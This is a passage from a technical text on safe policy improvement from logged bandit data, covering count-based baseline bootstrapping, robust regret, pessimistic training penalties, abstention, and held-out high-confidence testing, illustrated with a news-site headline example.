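The candidate picks the better headline in both contexts. It gains 0.006 clicks per visit on phones and 0.002 on desktops, or 0.004 overall. But a log of 20,000 rounds contains only about 100 desktop visits that showed headline B, and only about five of those led to a click, each with a weight of 100. The mean of (w − 1)²r, which determines the noise in the paired estimate D, is 0.05 on phones and 5.1 on desktops.

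The table compares this candidate with three policies derived from it. The last column assumes normal errors and a test at δ = 0.05.

| Policy | True improvement | Standard error of D | Ratio | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate everywhere | 0.0040 | 0.0114 | 0.35 | 10% |
| Half candidate, half π0 everywhere | 0.0020 | 0.0057 | 0.35 | 10% |
| Candidate on phones, π0 on desktops | 0.0030 | 0.0011 | 2.7 | 85% |
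| Candidate on desktops, π0 on phones | 0.0010 | 0.0113 | 0.09 | 6% |

Mixing leaves the ratio unchanged. If the site instead returns to π0 on desktops, every desktop round has a weight of 1 and adds nothing to D. This reduces the improvement by a quarter and the standard error by 90 per cent. The largest weight also falls from 100 to 2, which cuts the empirical Bernstein margin from 0.074 to 0.0039.

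### Copying π0 where the log is thin

A simple way to build such policies is to use counts from the log. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) developed the method for reinforcement learning in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. Bandit data involve only one step, so the procedure is short.

1. Count how often each action occurs in each context in the training rounds, and estimate its average reward.
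2. If a context-action pair occurs fewer than N times, give the action the same probability as π0 does.
3. Add up π0's probabilities for the remaining actions in that context, and give the total to the one with the highest estimated reward.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate the rule with four actions, two of which are rare. They also describe a looser version that lets the policy lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it.

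| Action | Estimated reward | π0 | Seen N times? | Copying rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 has the highest estimate, but neither rule raises its probability, because the estimate comes from too few rounds. The rules differ on action 1, which only the looser rule drops. Dropping it makes sense if π0 is a good policy and has a reason for choosing some actions rarely. However, the looser rule can also drop a rare but excellent action that happened to do badly in the log or not appear there, a mistake the copying rule avoids.

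For bandit data with rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee follows from Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates for all pairs seen at least N times are within ε = √( ln(2|X||A|/δ) / (2N) ) of the truth, where |X| and |A| are the numbers of contexts and actions. The new policy never looks worse than π0 on the estimates, and each unit of probability it moves from one action to another can be misjudged by at most 2ε. Therefore

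V(π) ≥ V(π0) − q √( 2 ln(2|X||A|/δ) / N )

where q is the share of probability that the policy moves, averaged over contexts. The policy may thus be worse than π0, but only by a limited amount, or slack. The original theorem also allows for a slack, from which it subtracts the estimated gain. Its slack is larger because the method must also estimate how actions change the state.

Suppose the news site's training log also has 20,000 rounds. Each headline then appears about 5,000 times on phones, and headline B appears about 100 times on desktops. If N is between about 100 and 5,000, the rule produces the phone-only policy. A higher N leaves π0 unchanged everywhere. If N is lower, the rule can choose the desktop headline based on about five clicks. If B's true click rate on desktops were 0.030, B would still look better than A about one time in eight, and switching desktops to B would lower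 the site's overall click rate from 0.050 to 0.043 despite the gain on phones.

The guarantee is far too loose to use for choosing N on this site. The phone-only policy moves a quarter of the probability, so even with N = 5,000 the slack is 0.011, almost four times the true gain. The same policy passes a t-test on fresh rounds 85 per cent of the time. In practice, the count rule is good for constructing a candidate, but the safety guarantee has to come from the test.

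The gap is much wider in the original setting. *More for Less* (2023) rearranges the theorem to give the N needed for a slack ζ, leaving out the estimated gain:

N = 32 V_max² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²) · ln( 2|X||A| 2^|X| / δ )

Here V_max bounds the total reward and γ is the discount on later rewards. Laroche and colleagues' first experiment uses a grid of 25 states with four actions, γ = 0.95 and a total reward of at most 1. With δ = 0.05 and a slack of 0.1, which is half the difference between their baseline and the best policy, the formula requires about 33 million observations of every state-action pair. But their experiments used thresholds such as 10 and 20.

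These small thresholds worked well. Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid experiment 100,000 times and averaged the worst 1 per cent of runs. On average, ordinary learning beat the baseline, but it fairly often produced catastrophic policies because it relied on actions seen only once or twice. The looser rule stayed above the baseline even in the worst runs. The copying rule fell slightly below it only with a low N and the smallest datasets. When a uniformly random policy collected the data, the copying rule did slightly better than the looser one, since rare actions were no longer likely to be bad.

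The quality of the baseline matters too. In randomly generated problems with a near-optimal baseline, only the two count-based methods avoided serious losses. With a poor baseline, ordinary learning was safe and performed better, while the count-based methods were too cautious on small datasets. CIR-HPO has the same weakness when π0 is close to random.

Counting works only when contexts recur, and a news site that describes each visit by fifty numbers will hardly ever see the same context twice. Engineers can group similar contexts, or replace the count with a sum of similarities to logged rounds, as Laroche and colleagues do in a helicopter simulation. Neither fix guarantees safety, because the policy may do well on average across a group but badly in the part that the log covers poorly. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the hard threshold with a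 limit on the total change in each context, giving more weight to changes in poorly estimated actions. If nobody recorded π0's probabilities, engineers can estimate them from the log. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for this approach when the numbers of states and actions are finite.

### Minimising robust baseline regret

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, let the size of each uncertainty decide where to depart from the baseline. They take the set of all environments consistent with the data and look for the policy whose improvement is largest in the worst of them:

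maximise over π: min over environments ξ of [ V(π, ξ) − V(π0, ξ) ]

The baseline π0 scores zero, so the best policy scores at least zero. If the true environment is in the set, the chosen policy therefore cannot be worse than π0, even by a small margin. The guarantee can fail only if the set excludes the true environment, which happens with probability at most δ.

The formula evaluates both policies in the same environment. Many methods instead compare the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case. Petrik and colleagues construct an example in which both policies pass through the same uncertain state and act identically there. Depending on what happens in that state, either the new policy earns 11 and the baseline 10, or the new policy earns −9 and the baseline −10. The new policy is better by 1 in either case, but it would be rejected if its worst case, −9, were compared with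 the baseline's best case, 10. Like the formula, the paired estimate D removes noise that the two policies share.

Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard when decisions affect later states. With bandit data and a separate confidence interval for each context-action pair, it has a simple solution. Moving probability from action a to action b is certain to help only if the lower limit for b exceeds the upper limit for a. The best policy therefore changes π0 in each context by moving probability to the action with the highest lower limit from every action whose upper limit is below that lower limit. All other probabilities stay the same.

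This rule is cautious on the news site. Suppose the phone estimates equal the true click rates and four normal intervals hold together with 95 per cent probability. The lower limit for A is then 0.048 and the upper limit for B is 0.051. Because A's lower limit is below B's upper limit, the rule keeps π0 on phones as well as on desktops. It would need about 8,200 rounds per headline, instead of 5,000, before it changed anything. The rule compares a low value for A with a high value for B, although both estimates are unlikely to be that wrong in the same log. This is a milder version of the separate comparison that Petrik and colleagues criticise.

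Randomising between two actions can also give a better worst case than always choosing either one. In another of their examples, one action beats the baseline by 1 in the first possible environment and equals it in the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected gain of ½.

For sequential problems, Petrik and colleagues propose an approximation that treats the effects of the baseline's own actions as known. In their simulations, this approximation improved on the baseline even with few samples. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline takes every action with some probability, the approximation treats all effects as known and becomes ordinary learning without protection. This objection is serious for logged bandit data, because importance weighting requires a logging policy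 that takes every relevant action. Engineers with bandit data don't need the approximation, though, since the exact rule is easy to compute.

### Penalising uncertainty during training

Counts and confidence intervals for individual context-action pairs are impractical when a policy has thousands of parameters and contexts never repeat. Pessimistic learning instead subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the training objective. A change to the policy then improves the objective only if it raises the estimated reward by more than it raises the penalty, so the policy can move further from π0 where the data are plentiful.

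Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, introduced the best-known version for logged bandit data. In terms of rewards, it maximises

clipped IPS(π) − λ · (standard error of clipped IPS)

This objective resembles the conservative score in CIR-HPO, but it is used to train each policy, not to rank finished ones. It is based on a theorem that gives a lower bound on the value of every policy in a class simultaneously. The bound is very loose for values as small as click rates. Even if the class contained only the near candidate from the running example, the bound would subtract about 0.030, ten times the t margin, from an estimate of 0.053. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore treat λ as a hyperparameter.

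π0 does not appear in the theorem, and the objective penalizes it like any other policy because its value estimate also has a standard error. A policy that gives every logged action a probability of zero avoids the penalty, since its estimate and standard error are both zero. On the news site, such a policy scores higher than π0 once λ exceeds about 32. Swaminathan and Joachims recommend keeping λ low enough that π0 scores higher than a policy like this.

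They tested the method on bandit logs made from classification data, as in their work on propensity overfitting. They trained the logging policy on 5 per cent of the data. The figures are the average number of wrong labels per item over ten runs, for the version of each method that processes all the data at once.

| Dataset | Logging policy | IPS without penalty | With variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
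| Scene | 1.543 | 1.193 | 1.168 |
| Yeast | 5.547 | 4.635 | 4.480 |
| TMC | 3.445 | 2.808 | 2.197 |
| LYRL | 1.463 | 0.921 | 0.918 |

The penalty helped on every dataset, greatly on TMC and hardly at all on LYRL. These results are little evidence of safety, because the logging policy was so weak that training without a penalty also beat it. In a more relevant experiment, Swaminathan and Joachims trained the logging policy on increasing shares of the Yeast data, up to all of it, and their method still found a policy that was on average at least as good as the logging policy.

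The theory behind such penalties became much stronger with Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*. They maximise V̂(π) − R(π), where V̂ is a doubly robust estimate and the penalty R(π) is large enough to cover the estimation error of every policy simultaneously. The chosen policy π̂ then satisfies, for any policy π in the class,

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − R(π̂) ≥ V̂(π) − R(π) ≥ V(π) − 2R(π)

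The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the highest penalised score. As with logarithmic smoothing, noise in the other policies' estimates doesn't affect the bound. If the best policy chooses actions that π0 tried often, π̂ is nearly as good. Earlier guarantees required π0 to try every action with at least some minimum probability, but this bound only needs π0 to overlap with the best policy to be useful.

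If π0 is in the class, substituting it for π limits the loss relative to π0 to 2R(π0), so the guarantee again allows some slack. But Jin and colleagues consider only classes of deterministic policies, which exclude any logging policy that randomises. Their method competes with the best well-covered policy, which may or may not be better than π0.

The constants are also large. The penalty R(π) multiplies a measure of poor overlap by a factor β, which grows with the complexity of the class. With 20,000 rounds, two headlines that π0 shows equally often, the simplest nontrivial class and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires β to be about 58. The penalty is then about 0.58, more than ten times the site's click rate.

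PAC-Bayesian bounds penalise complexity, measured by how far the learned distribution over policies moves from a reference distribution chosen before training. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) applies this to logged bandit data and centres the reference on the logging policy, π0. Training then penalises the squared distance between the new policy's parameters and those of π0, which is simpler to compute than a variance penalty. This pulls the policy towards π0, but the bound covers only the new policy's own value and does not limit the probability that this value is below π0's.

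A penalty can use π0 as its baseline if it is based on the noise in the estimated improvement. In *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits*, Girard, Bibaut and colleagues (2025) clip w, multiply each outcome by w − 1 instead of w, and base the penalty on the average of (w − 1)². For the policy that collected the data, the estimate and this average are both zero. They designed the method for a system that updates its policy after every round, and their guarantee compares the system's total loss with that of the best policy in the class. With a fixed log, engineers can apply the same idea by maximising D(π) minus a multiple of its standard error. If π0 is in the class, the chosen policy has a penalised improvement of at least zero on the training rounds, but it can still do worse than π0 on new ones.

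### Abstaining where good policies disagree

Sawarni and colleagues compare policies to find the contexts where the right action is uncertain. If several policies do almost equally well on the log but choose different actions for some visitors, we can't tell from the log which action is right for those visitors, so the learned policy abstains. The method handles two actions, such as treating or not treating a patient.

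1. Split the training rounds into two halves. On the first half, find the policy with the highest estimated value.
2. Collect all policies whose estimated value is close to the highest. How close depends on the amount of data and on how much the two policies differ.
3. Turn each of these into an abstaining policy, which acts where it agrees with the top policy and abstains where it doesn't.
4. On the second half, choose the abstaining policy with the highest score. Each abstention scores the average reward of the two actions plus a bonus p.

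Abstaining earns the average of the two actions' rewards plus the bonus p, while choosing the better action earns that average plus half the difference between the rewards. Abstaining therefore scores higher whenever the difference is below 2p. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, with a fixed positive bonus, the abstaining policy's score falls short of the best policy's value by an amount that shrinks like 1/n. Without a bonus or other assumptions, the usual rate is 1/√n.

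To get a policy that can run, they replace every abstention with the baseline's choice. They do this for a grid of bonuses, starting with the smallest, and test each policy on separate rounds. The first policy whose lower bound on the improvement is positive replaces the baseline. Because there are k tests, they apply the Bonferroni correction and run each at an error rate of δ/k. This makes each test harder to pass. With five tests, the phone-only policy would pass 64 per cent of the time instead of 85.

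The 1/n result does not carry over to the deployed policy, whose safety guarantee comes entirely from the tests. During training, an abstention earns the value of a coin toss plus p, but after deployment it earns whatever the baseline earns. Abstaining can therefore be worth more or less than it was in training, depending on how good the baseline is.

Sawarni and colleagues simulated a treatment whose effect is 2(X₁ + X₂ − 1), where X₁ and X₂ are two of five context variables, each uniform between 0 and 1. The bonuses were 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and δ was 0.05. Under the 2p rule, abstaining is the better choice for 2 per cent of people at the smallest positive bonus and 36 per cent at the largest. The simulations varied the noise, the quality of the baseline and the number of samples (200 to 5,000). The paper reports 100 repetitions per setting in the main text but 500 in the appendix.

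The experiments compared the abstention method with two versions of Thomas and colleagues' algorithm and with plain welfare maximisation, which trains the policy with the highest estimated value and tests it once. Over more than 2,000 repetitions, the abstention method returned a policy worse than the baseline in at most 5 per cent of cases. With up to 500 samples, plain welfare maximisation did better than abstention. With 1,000 or more, abstention had the highest improvement rate and the largest average gain. Abstention probably did worse in small samples because it splits the training data in two and has to pass a stricter test.

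The treatment effects in this simulation average two thirds in size, so the same grid would not suit the news site, where the headlines' click rates differ by only 0.012 on phones and 0.002 on desktops. A bonus above 0.006 would make abstaining score higher than acting in both contexts, and one between 0.001 and 0.006 would do so only on desktops. Sawarni and colleagues also leave open how to run the method efficiently with popular kinds of policy, such as decision trees.

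### The tuning that remains

These methods all add a setting of their own (the threshold N, the penalty strength λ or β, or the bonus p), and choosing it by the best validation score brings back the original problem. Common practice makes this worse. Swaminathan and Joachims try seven values of λ and keep the one with the best plain IPS score on a quarter of the log. Jin and colleagues choose β by cross-validating an unpenalized value estimate. Both methods are pessimistic in training, but their degree of pessimism is selected with a score that ignores uncertainty.

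In the two-context example, suppose the site uses 20,000 validation rounds to choose between a low N, which gives the full candidate, and a higher N, which gives the phone-only policy. If the site chooses by plain score, it picks the full candidate in about 53 per cent of logs, and the chosen policy passes a test on another 20,000 rounds about 45 per cent of the time. If it chooses by the lower bound on the improvement instead, it picks the phone-only policy about 90 per cent of the time, and the chance of passing rises to nearly 80 per cent.

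The new setting is still easier to tune than the original hyperparameters, as long as making it more cautious moves the policy back towards π0. Raising N or a penalty on the improvement does this, so a site that is too cautious only misses a gain. Raising Swaminathan and Joachims's λ does not, because it eventually favours policies that avoid the logged actions.

Engineers also have to choose some settings more precisely than others. Laroche and colleagues compared their count rule with a method that subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely seen actions. On the grid, the penalty method did very well on average at a strength of 0.003. At 0.002 or below it behaved like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 or above its policies kept the agent where data were plentiful, regardless of the goal. The count rule worked over a much wider range of N.

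The site could also choose the threshold without looking at any rewards, by deciding in advance to raise an action's probability only where π0 chooses it at least 10 per cent of the time. This rule keeps every weight at or below 10 and gives the phone-only policy. Because the logged clicks don't affect the threshold, choosing it adds no optimistic bias. But the rule ignores the size of the effect. If desktop readers clicked on headline B 20 per cent of the time, even 100 showings would be enough for the full candidate to pass the test in about 95 per cent of logs, but the rule would still keep π0 on desktops.

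## Testing the chosen policy on data the search has not used

Even a careful search can choose a policy that is worse than π0. To limit the chance of deploying one, engineers can test the chosen policy on rounds that the search did not use.

1. Divide the log at random into a search part and a test part.
2. Use the search part in any way to train and compare candidates, and choose one of them.
3. On the test part, compute a lower confidence bound on that candidate's improvement over π0, at level δ.
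4. Deploy the candidate if the bound is positive. Otherwise keep π0.

### Why the guarantee holds for any search

Let S be the search part of the data, Δ the chosen candidate's true improvement V(π) − V(π0), and L the lower bound from the test part. The procedure makes a mistake only if Δ is negative and L is positive.

Hold S fixed. The candidate is then one definite policy, so Δ is a fixed number, while the test part is still a random sample that is independent of S. If Δ is zero or more, no mistake is possible. If Δ is negative, a positive L lies above Δ, which happens with probability at most δ if the bound is valid. Averaging over all possible search parts gives

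P(mistake) ≤ δ · P(Δ < 0) ≤ δ

The proof doesn't depend on the number of candidates or the search method, so a search over a million settings gets the same guarantee as an engineer's guess. The middle expression also shows that the bound on the chance of a mistake is lower when the search is less likely to end with a policy worse than π0. If three searches in ten end with a worse policy, the chance of a mistake at δ = 0.05 is at most 1.5 per cent, rather than 5 per cent.

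The proof requires a bound that is valid for a single fixed policy, so the guarantee is only approximate with the t bound. It also requires engineers to settle everything about the test before they see the test data. According to *StepCOPS* (2026), a method for choosing between language-model policies, this includes the candidates, the fitted reward and propensity models, the clipping thresholds, the hyperparameters, the rules for breaking ties and all preprocessing.

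The search can still use the contexts of the test rounds. Bastani and colleagues prove that the inverse propensity estimate remains unbiased even when the policy depends on the search data and the test contexts, as long as the test actions and rewards stay hidden from the search. The estimate is then of the average improvement on those test rounds, which may differ a little from the improvement on future ones.

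### High Confidence Policy Improvement

The best-known version of this procedure is Thomas and colleagues' High Confidence Policy Improvement (HCPI) algorithm. They designed it for reinforcement learning, where each record is a sequence of decisions and its weight is the product of the weights at each step. With bandit data, each sequence has a single step.

Thomas and colleagues use a simple case to explain why HCPI reserves data for its test. If an algorithm tests two policies on the same data, each with an error rate of up to δ, and returns one that passes, it errs whenever either test errs, so its error rate can reach 2δ. HCPI therefore runs just one test on the four fifths of the data that it reserves. The test can use any of three lower bounds.

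- **Concentration inequality.** This is an empirical Bernstein bound with a cap. Any weighted reward above a threshold c counts as c, which can only lower the average, and c replaces the largest possible term in the margin. The algorithm picks c on a twentieth of the data and computes the bound on the rest.
- **Student's t.** This is the same t bound as before.
- **Bootstrap.** The algorithm draws 2,000 new samples from the data with replacement and averages each one. It takes the bound from the lower tail of these averages, after correcting for bias and skewness.

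To compare the bounds, Thomas and colleagues drew between 20 and 2,000 values from a skewed gamma distribution and repeated this 100,000 times. They set δ = 0.05, which allows a bound to exceed the true mean 5 per cent of the time, but the concentration bound never exceeded it. The t bound was too conservative in small samples, and its error rate approached 5 per cent in large ones. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5 per cent at every sample size.

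These results may be too optimistic for click data. The gamma distribution in the test has a skewness of 1.4, whereas clicks at a rate of 0.05 have a skewness of about 4 even before weighting. The bootstrap also can't draw an event missing from the log, so it fails in the same way as the t bound when the log lacks a rare action that π0 depends on.

HCPI chooses its candidate by predicting the result of the test. For each policy, it predicts the lower bound using the estimate and standard deviation from the search part and the number of rounds in the test part. Among the policies whose predicted bound is above the target, it submits the one with the highest estimated value. If there are none, it submits the policy with the highest predicted bound.

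This rule's prediction treats a noisy estimate as exact. Suppose the news site searches on 4,000 of its 20,000 rounds and tests on the other 16,000, using paired estimates of the improvement. A far candidate's estimate has a standard error of 0.0072 on the search part, but the rule subtracts only 0.0059, the margin expected on the larger test part. Six or seven of the hundred far candidates will then be predicted to pass, with estimated gains at least twice the near candidate's true gain. HCPI would nearly always submit one of them to the test. That candidate would almost certainly fail, so the site would be safe but would rarely improve its policy.

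Thomas and colleagues noticed this tendency to overfit when data are scarce, and they offer a second version that searches only among mixtures of a new policy with π0. If the two policies are mixed equally, an action that π0 takes with probability 0.4 has a probability between 0.2 and 0.7 in the mixture. They choose the shares by cross-validation within the search part. On the mountain car problem, a standard test in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the second version with the concentration bound found an improvement using 400 sequences, compared with 900 for the first.

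Cho and colleagues replace the yes-or-no prediction with an estimated probability of passing,

Φ( D / SE − 1.645 )

at δ = 0.05, where Φ is the normal distribution function, D the estimated improvement, and SE the standard error expected on the test part. They submit the candidate with the highest product of this probability and D. Over 500 simulations at each error level, their method passed the test more than twice as often as HCPI's t version on two synthetic problems. It passed about 50 per cent more often on data from the French job-counselling trial. Part of the advantage comes from their use of a doubly robust estimator, so the results don't show how much the selection rule contributes. By their own account, the estimated probabilities are also too optimistic when the search part is small.

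### HCPI's experiments

Thomas and colleagues tested HCPI on a small grid, mountain car and a simulation of online advertising built from a large company's data. They set δ = 0.05 and used an estimate of the starting policy's value as the target. On mountain car, HCPI with the concentration bound never returned a new policy when given 50 sequences, but with 5,000 it returned an optimal policy under all three bounds. The bootstrap needed the least data.

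An incremental version of the method, called Daedalus, deploys each policy that passes the test and uses it to collect new data. With 200 sequences on mountain car, the single-batch method reached about 0.6 of the maximum return. Daedalus reached between 0.7 and 0.86, because better policies collect data that is more informative about policies that are better still. With the bootstrap, Daedalus found improvements after as few as 50 sequences.

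In the incremental runs, the method never accepted a policy below the target on the grid or in the advertising simulation, and it accepted one in less than 0.6 per cent of cases on mountain car. These rates are far below the permitted 5 per cent, but they are weak evidence of how the method performs in difficult cases. On the grid, Thomas and colleagues deliberately chose a starting policy that left room for improvement. The advertising results come from only ten trials, and ten without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 26 per cent per trial, at 95 per cent confidence.

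### Choosing a policy that is likely to pass

HCPI accounts for the test when it picks a candidate. The inference-aware policy optimisation of Bastani and colleagues goes further by designing the policy to trade off expected improvement against the expected z-score, which is the improvement divided by the standard error of its inverse propensity estimate. A policy with an expected z-score of 2.49 passes a test at δ = 0.05 about 80 per cent of the time.

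With two actions, the best trade-offs have a simple form. In each context, the policy moves probability q from the worse action to the better one:

q = (Nζ/2) × gain / variance

Here N is the number of test rounds, the gain is the difference between the two expected rewards, and the variance measures the noise that a full shift of probability would add to the estimate. When q exceeds the worse action's probability under π0, the policy gives that action zero probability. The setting ζ controls how much noise the policy may add for each unit of expected gain. Bastani and colleagues recommend setting ζ below 2λ/Z² to aim for an improvement λ with an expected z-score of at least Z.

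In the earlier two-context example, with 20,000 test rounds, λ = 0.003 and Z = 2.49, the formula gives a limit of 0.00097 for ζ, and Nζ/2 is 9.7.

| Context | Better headline | Gain | Variance | q from the formula | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phone | A | 0.012 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.50, all that B had |
| desktop | B | 0.002 | 5.25 | 0.0037 | 0.0037 |

The resulting policy always shows headline A on phones and raises B's share on desktops from 1 to about 1.4 per cent. This is almost the same as the phone-only policy that a count threshold produced, but the formula depends on the size of the gain as well as the amount of data. If B were much better on desktops, the formula would move more probability towards it.

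Bastani and colleagues also derive the highest expected z-score that any policy can reach. With two actions, it is the square root of the sum, over all test rounds, of gain²/variance. In the example it is about 2.7, so no policy could pass this test more than about 85 per cent of the time. An engineer can calculate this from guessed click rates before training a policy, to check whether the log could support an improvement.

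In practice, a model has to supply the expected rewards and variances. Bastani and colleagues tried the method on a trial that had sent about 680,000 pharmacy patients either one of 22 flu vaccination reminders or none. They trained random forests on 474,667 patients and kept 203,429 for the test. By the model's estimates, sending each patient the reminder with the highest prediction would raise the vaccination rate by 20 per cent. On the test data, the estimated gain was 3.5 per cent and was not significantly different from zero. An inference-aware policy also had an estimated gain of 3.5 per cent, but it was significant at the 95 per cent level. A more cautious policy had about half that gain, significant at the 99 per cent level.

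The comparison shows how much noise a policy can avoid by staying closer to the logging policy, but it isn't a proper safety test. Bastani and colleagues evaluated many policies with different settings of ζ on the same test data and seem to have picked these two based on those results. A practitioner would have to choose ζ before testing and test only that policy.

Their second study simulated an agency assigning refugees to locations, with 24,327 people for training and 9,455 for testing. When refugees' characteristics made no difference to which location suited them best, no policy passed. When they made a small difference, choosing the location with the best prediction didn't produce a significant improvement, while inference-aware policies with similar gains were significant at the 99 per cent level.

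### How many rounds the test needs

Let σ² be the variance of one round's paired term, (w − 1)r, and Δ the improvement that the site wants to detect. The number of test rounds required is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / Δ²

where z₁ is 1.645 for δ = 0.05 and z₂ is 0.842 for a power of 80 per cent, the power being the chance that a policy with this improvement passes. The square of their sum is 6.18.

For the near candidate, σ² is 0.0140 and Δ is 0.003, so the test needs about 9,600 rounds. A second candidate has the same value, 0.053, but an average weight of 5.5 on its clicks instead of 1.3. Its mean of w²r is 5.5 × 0.053 = 0.2915, and its paired variance is 0.2915 − 0.106 + 0.050 = 0.2355, less a negligible amount. The test then needs about 162,000 rounds, 17 times as many, even though both policies would earn the site the same number of clicks. With 20,000 test rounds, the second candidate would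 pass only 22 per cent of the time.

Engineers can estimate σ² on the search part of the data. For Δ, it is safer to use the smallest improvement that would justify a change than the winner's estimated improvement, which selection tends to inflate. If the near candidate's gain were overestimated as 0.006, for example, the formula would give about 2,400 rounds, and the candidate would pass a test of that size only a third of the time.

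A larger test set leaves less data for the search. The table shows four ways to split the news site's 20,000 rounds, under the assumptions that the search ranks the 101 candidates by a lower bound on the improvement at δ = 0.1, that the errors in their IPS scores are normal and independent, and that the winner is tested with a t-test at δ = 0.05.

| Search rounds | Test rounds | Search picks the near candidate | Near candidate passes if picked | Site deploys it |
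|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 16,000 | 18% | 94% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 81% | 41% |
| 12,000 | 8,000 | 59% | 73% | 43% |
| 16,000 | 4,000 | 73% | 48% | 36% |

HCPI's split is the worst of the four here, because 4,000 rounds are far too few to distinguish one good candidate from a hundred noisy ones. The split would suit a search over a handful of candidates much better. In every row, the site deploys a far candidate less than 1 per cent of the time, so the split mainly affects how often the site finds the improvement.

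### What a pass means

The share of deployed policies that improve on π0 depends on the power of the test and on how many of the policies the engineers submit are good. Passing at δ = 0.05 therefore doesn't make a policy 95 per cent certain to be better than π0, as the example of the 100 teams showed.

Suppose a company tests 1,000 policies, each in a separate test, and 100 of them are real improvements. If the tests have 40 per cent power, 40 of these pass. If the other 900 pass 5 per cent of the time, another 45 pass. The company deploys 85 policies, of which 45, or about 53 per cent, are not improvements. The guarantee still holds, because only 4.5 per cent of all the tests ended in such a mistake.

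This is close to the worst case, because a policy exactly as good as π0 passes 5 per cent of the time and a worse one passes less often. If the 900 were all like the news site's far candidates, about one would pass a test with 16,000 rounds. However, a mature system probably has many candidates that barely differ from the existing policy. A wrong deployment then loses few clicks, but some of the improvements the company records are not real.

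More test data helps more than a stricter δ. If extra data raises the power to 80 per cent, the share of deployments that are not improvements falls from 53 to 36 per cent, and the company finds twice as many good policies. Lowering δ to 0.01 with the same amount of data reduces the share to 34 per cent, but the power drops to about 17 per cent, so the company misses most of the improvements.

The estimated gain of a policy that has passed the test is also too high on average, even though the search did not use the test data. This is because a policy is more likely to pass when chance has raised its estimate. At 40 per cent power, the estimated gain of a real improvement that passes is on average 1.7 times the true gain, and at 80 per cent power it is 1.14 times. Budget forecasts should therefore use new data, such as the first weeks of a partial rollout.

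A failed test doesn't show that a policy is worse than π0. The candidate with an average weight of 5.5 is better than π0 but fails 78 per cent of the time when tested on 20,000 rounds.

### Searching again after a failure

If engineers adjust a candidate after it fails and test it again on the same data, the proof no longer applies, because the new candidate depends on that data. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), a paper on safety tests for clinical decisions, likewise states that engineers must finalize the set of candidates before they see the test results, and that adding candidates after a failure would need a new argument for validity.

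On the news site, a far candidate has a 0.12 per cent chance of passing a test on 16,000 rounds. But if the engineers submit all hundred of them in turn, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 11 per cent. It would be higher if they used each failure to guide the next attempt, because the test part would then become another validation set.

Using fresh data for every attempt restores the guarantee for each test, but the chance of accepting at least one bad policy still grows with the number of attempts. Thomas and colleagues originally wrote that this chance is at most 2δ over k rounds of Daedalus. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected the limit to kδ. For ten attempts at δ = 0.05, the limit is therefore 50 per cent instead of 10. If the attempts were independent and every policy equalled π0, the chance of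 at least one pass would be 40 per cent.

Thomas and colleagues recommend a variant of Daedalus that reuses old test data, and the low error rates in their experiments come from this variant. They argue that the reuse introduces little bias, while the growing test set makes the bounds much tighter. Their argument is reasonable in their setting because the test data influence later candidates only weakly, mainly by determining which policy collects the next data. It is weaker when an engineer studies why a candidate failed and then fixes it, because this uses much more information from the test.

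### The same readers in both parts

A random split by round can put the same reader in both parts. A candidate may then learn the habits of particular readers from the search part and score higher on the test part because of them, although after deployment it will also serve readers who are in neither part.

Repeated visits also make the standard error too small. Suppose each reader contributes ten test rounds, and any two of a reader's paired terms have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times what the usual formula gives. A policy exactly as good as π0 would pass about 12 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

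Splitting the data by reader and computing the standard error from each reader's total solves this. Shared accounts and several devices per person make this harder, so engineers may have to group by household or exclude doubtful cases. *StepCOPS* similarly keeps each sequence of decisions within one part of the data.

### When a reward model does the testing

Engineers sometimes replace the importance-weighted test with the direct method, which reports the improvement that a reward model predicts. These estimates are much less noisy, but *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* shows that they can be entirely wrong even when the reward model is fitted to separate data.

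In the paper's first example, the treatment is a dose between 0 and 1. The true benefit rises steadily up to a dose of 0.99 and then drops to zero at 1. A straight line through the origin fits with a typical error of only 6 per cent of the highest benefit. But it predicts that the best dose is 1, with nearly the highest possible benefit, when the true benefit there is zero. The example assumes unlimited data, so a second model fitted to the other half of the log would be the same line and would overestimate the benefit of that dose by the same amount.

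A flexible model may not solve the problem, because it needs regularisation. In the paper's second example, an agency places refugees in two locations but sends nearly all of them to one, and a personal characteristic affects employment equally in both. The data make it hard to distinguish a general effect of the characteristic from an effect specific to the common location. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, attributes half of the effect to each. The model then predicts a gain from matching people to locations, although none exists, and separate samples reproduce the error.

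The paper also simulates refugee matching with 43 locations, in a setup where no feasible assignment could raise the expected employment rate. In each of 250 runs, models trained on 33,000 refugees were used to optimise the placement of another 1,000. With the kind of model used in an influential 2018 study, the predicted gain was around 60 per cent, within the range of 22 to 75 per cent that published studies had reported for real refugees. Refitting the models on resampled data reduced this false gain for some types of model but not for others. Inverse propensity estimates were unbiased but too noisy to be useful, because they could use only the few refugees whose logged location matched the new assignment.

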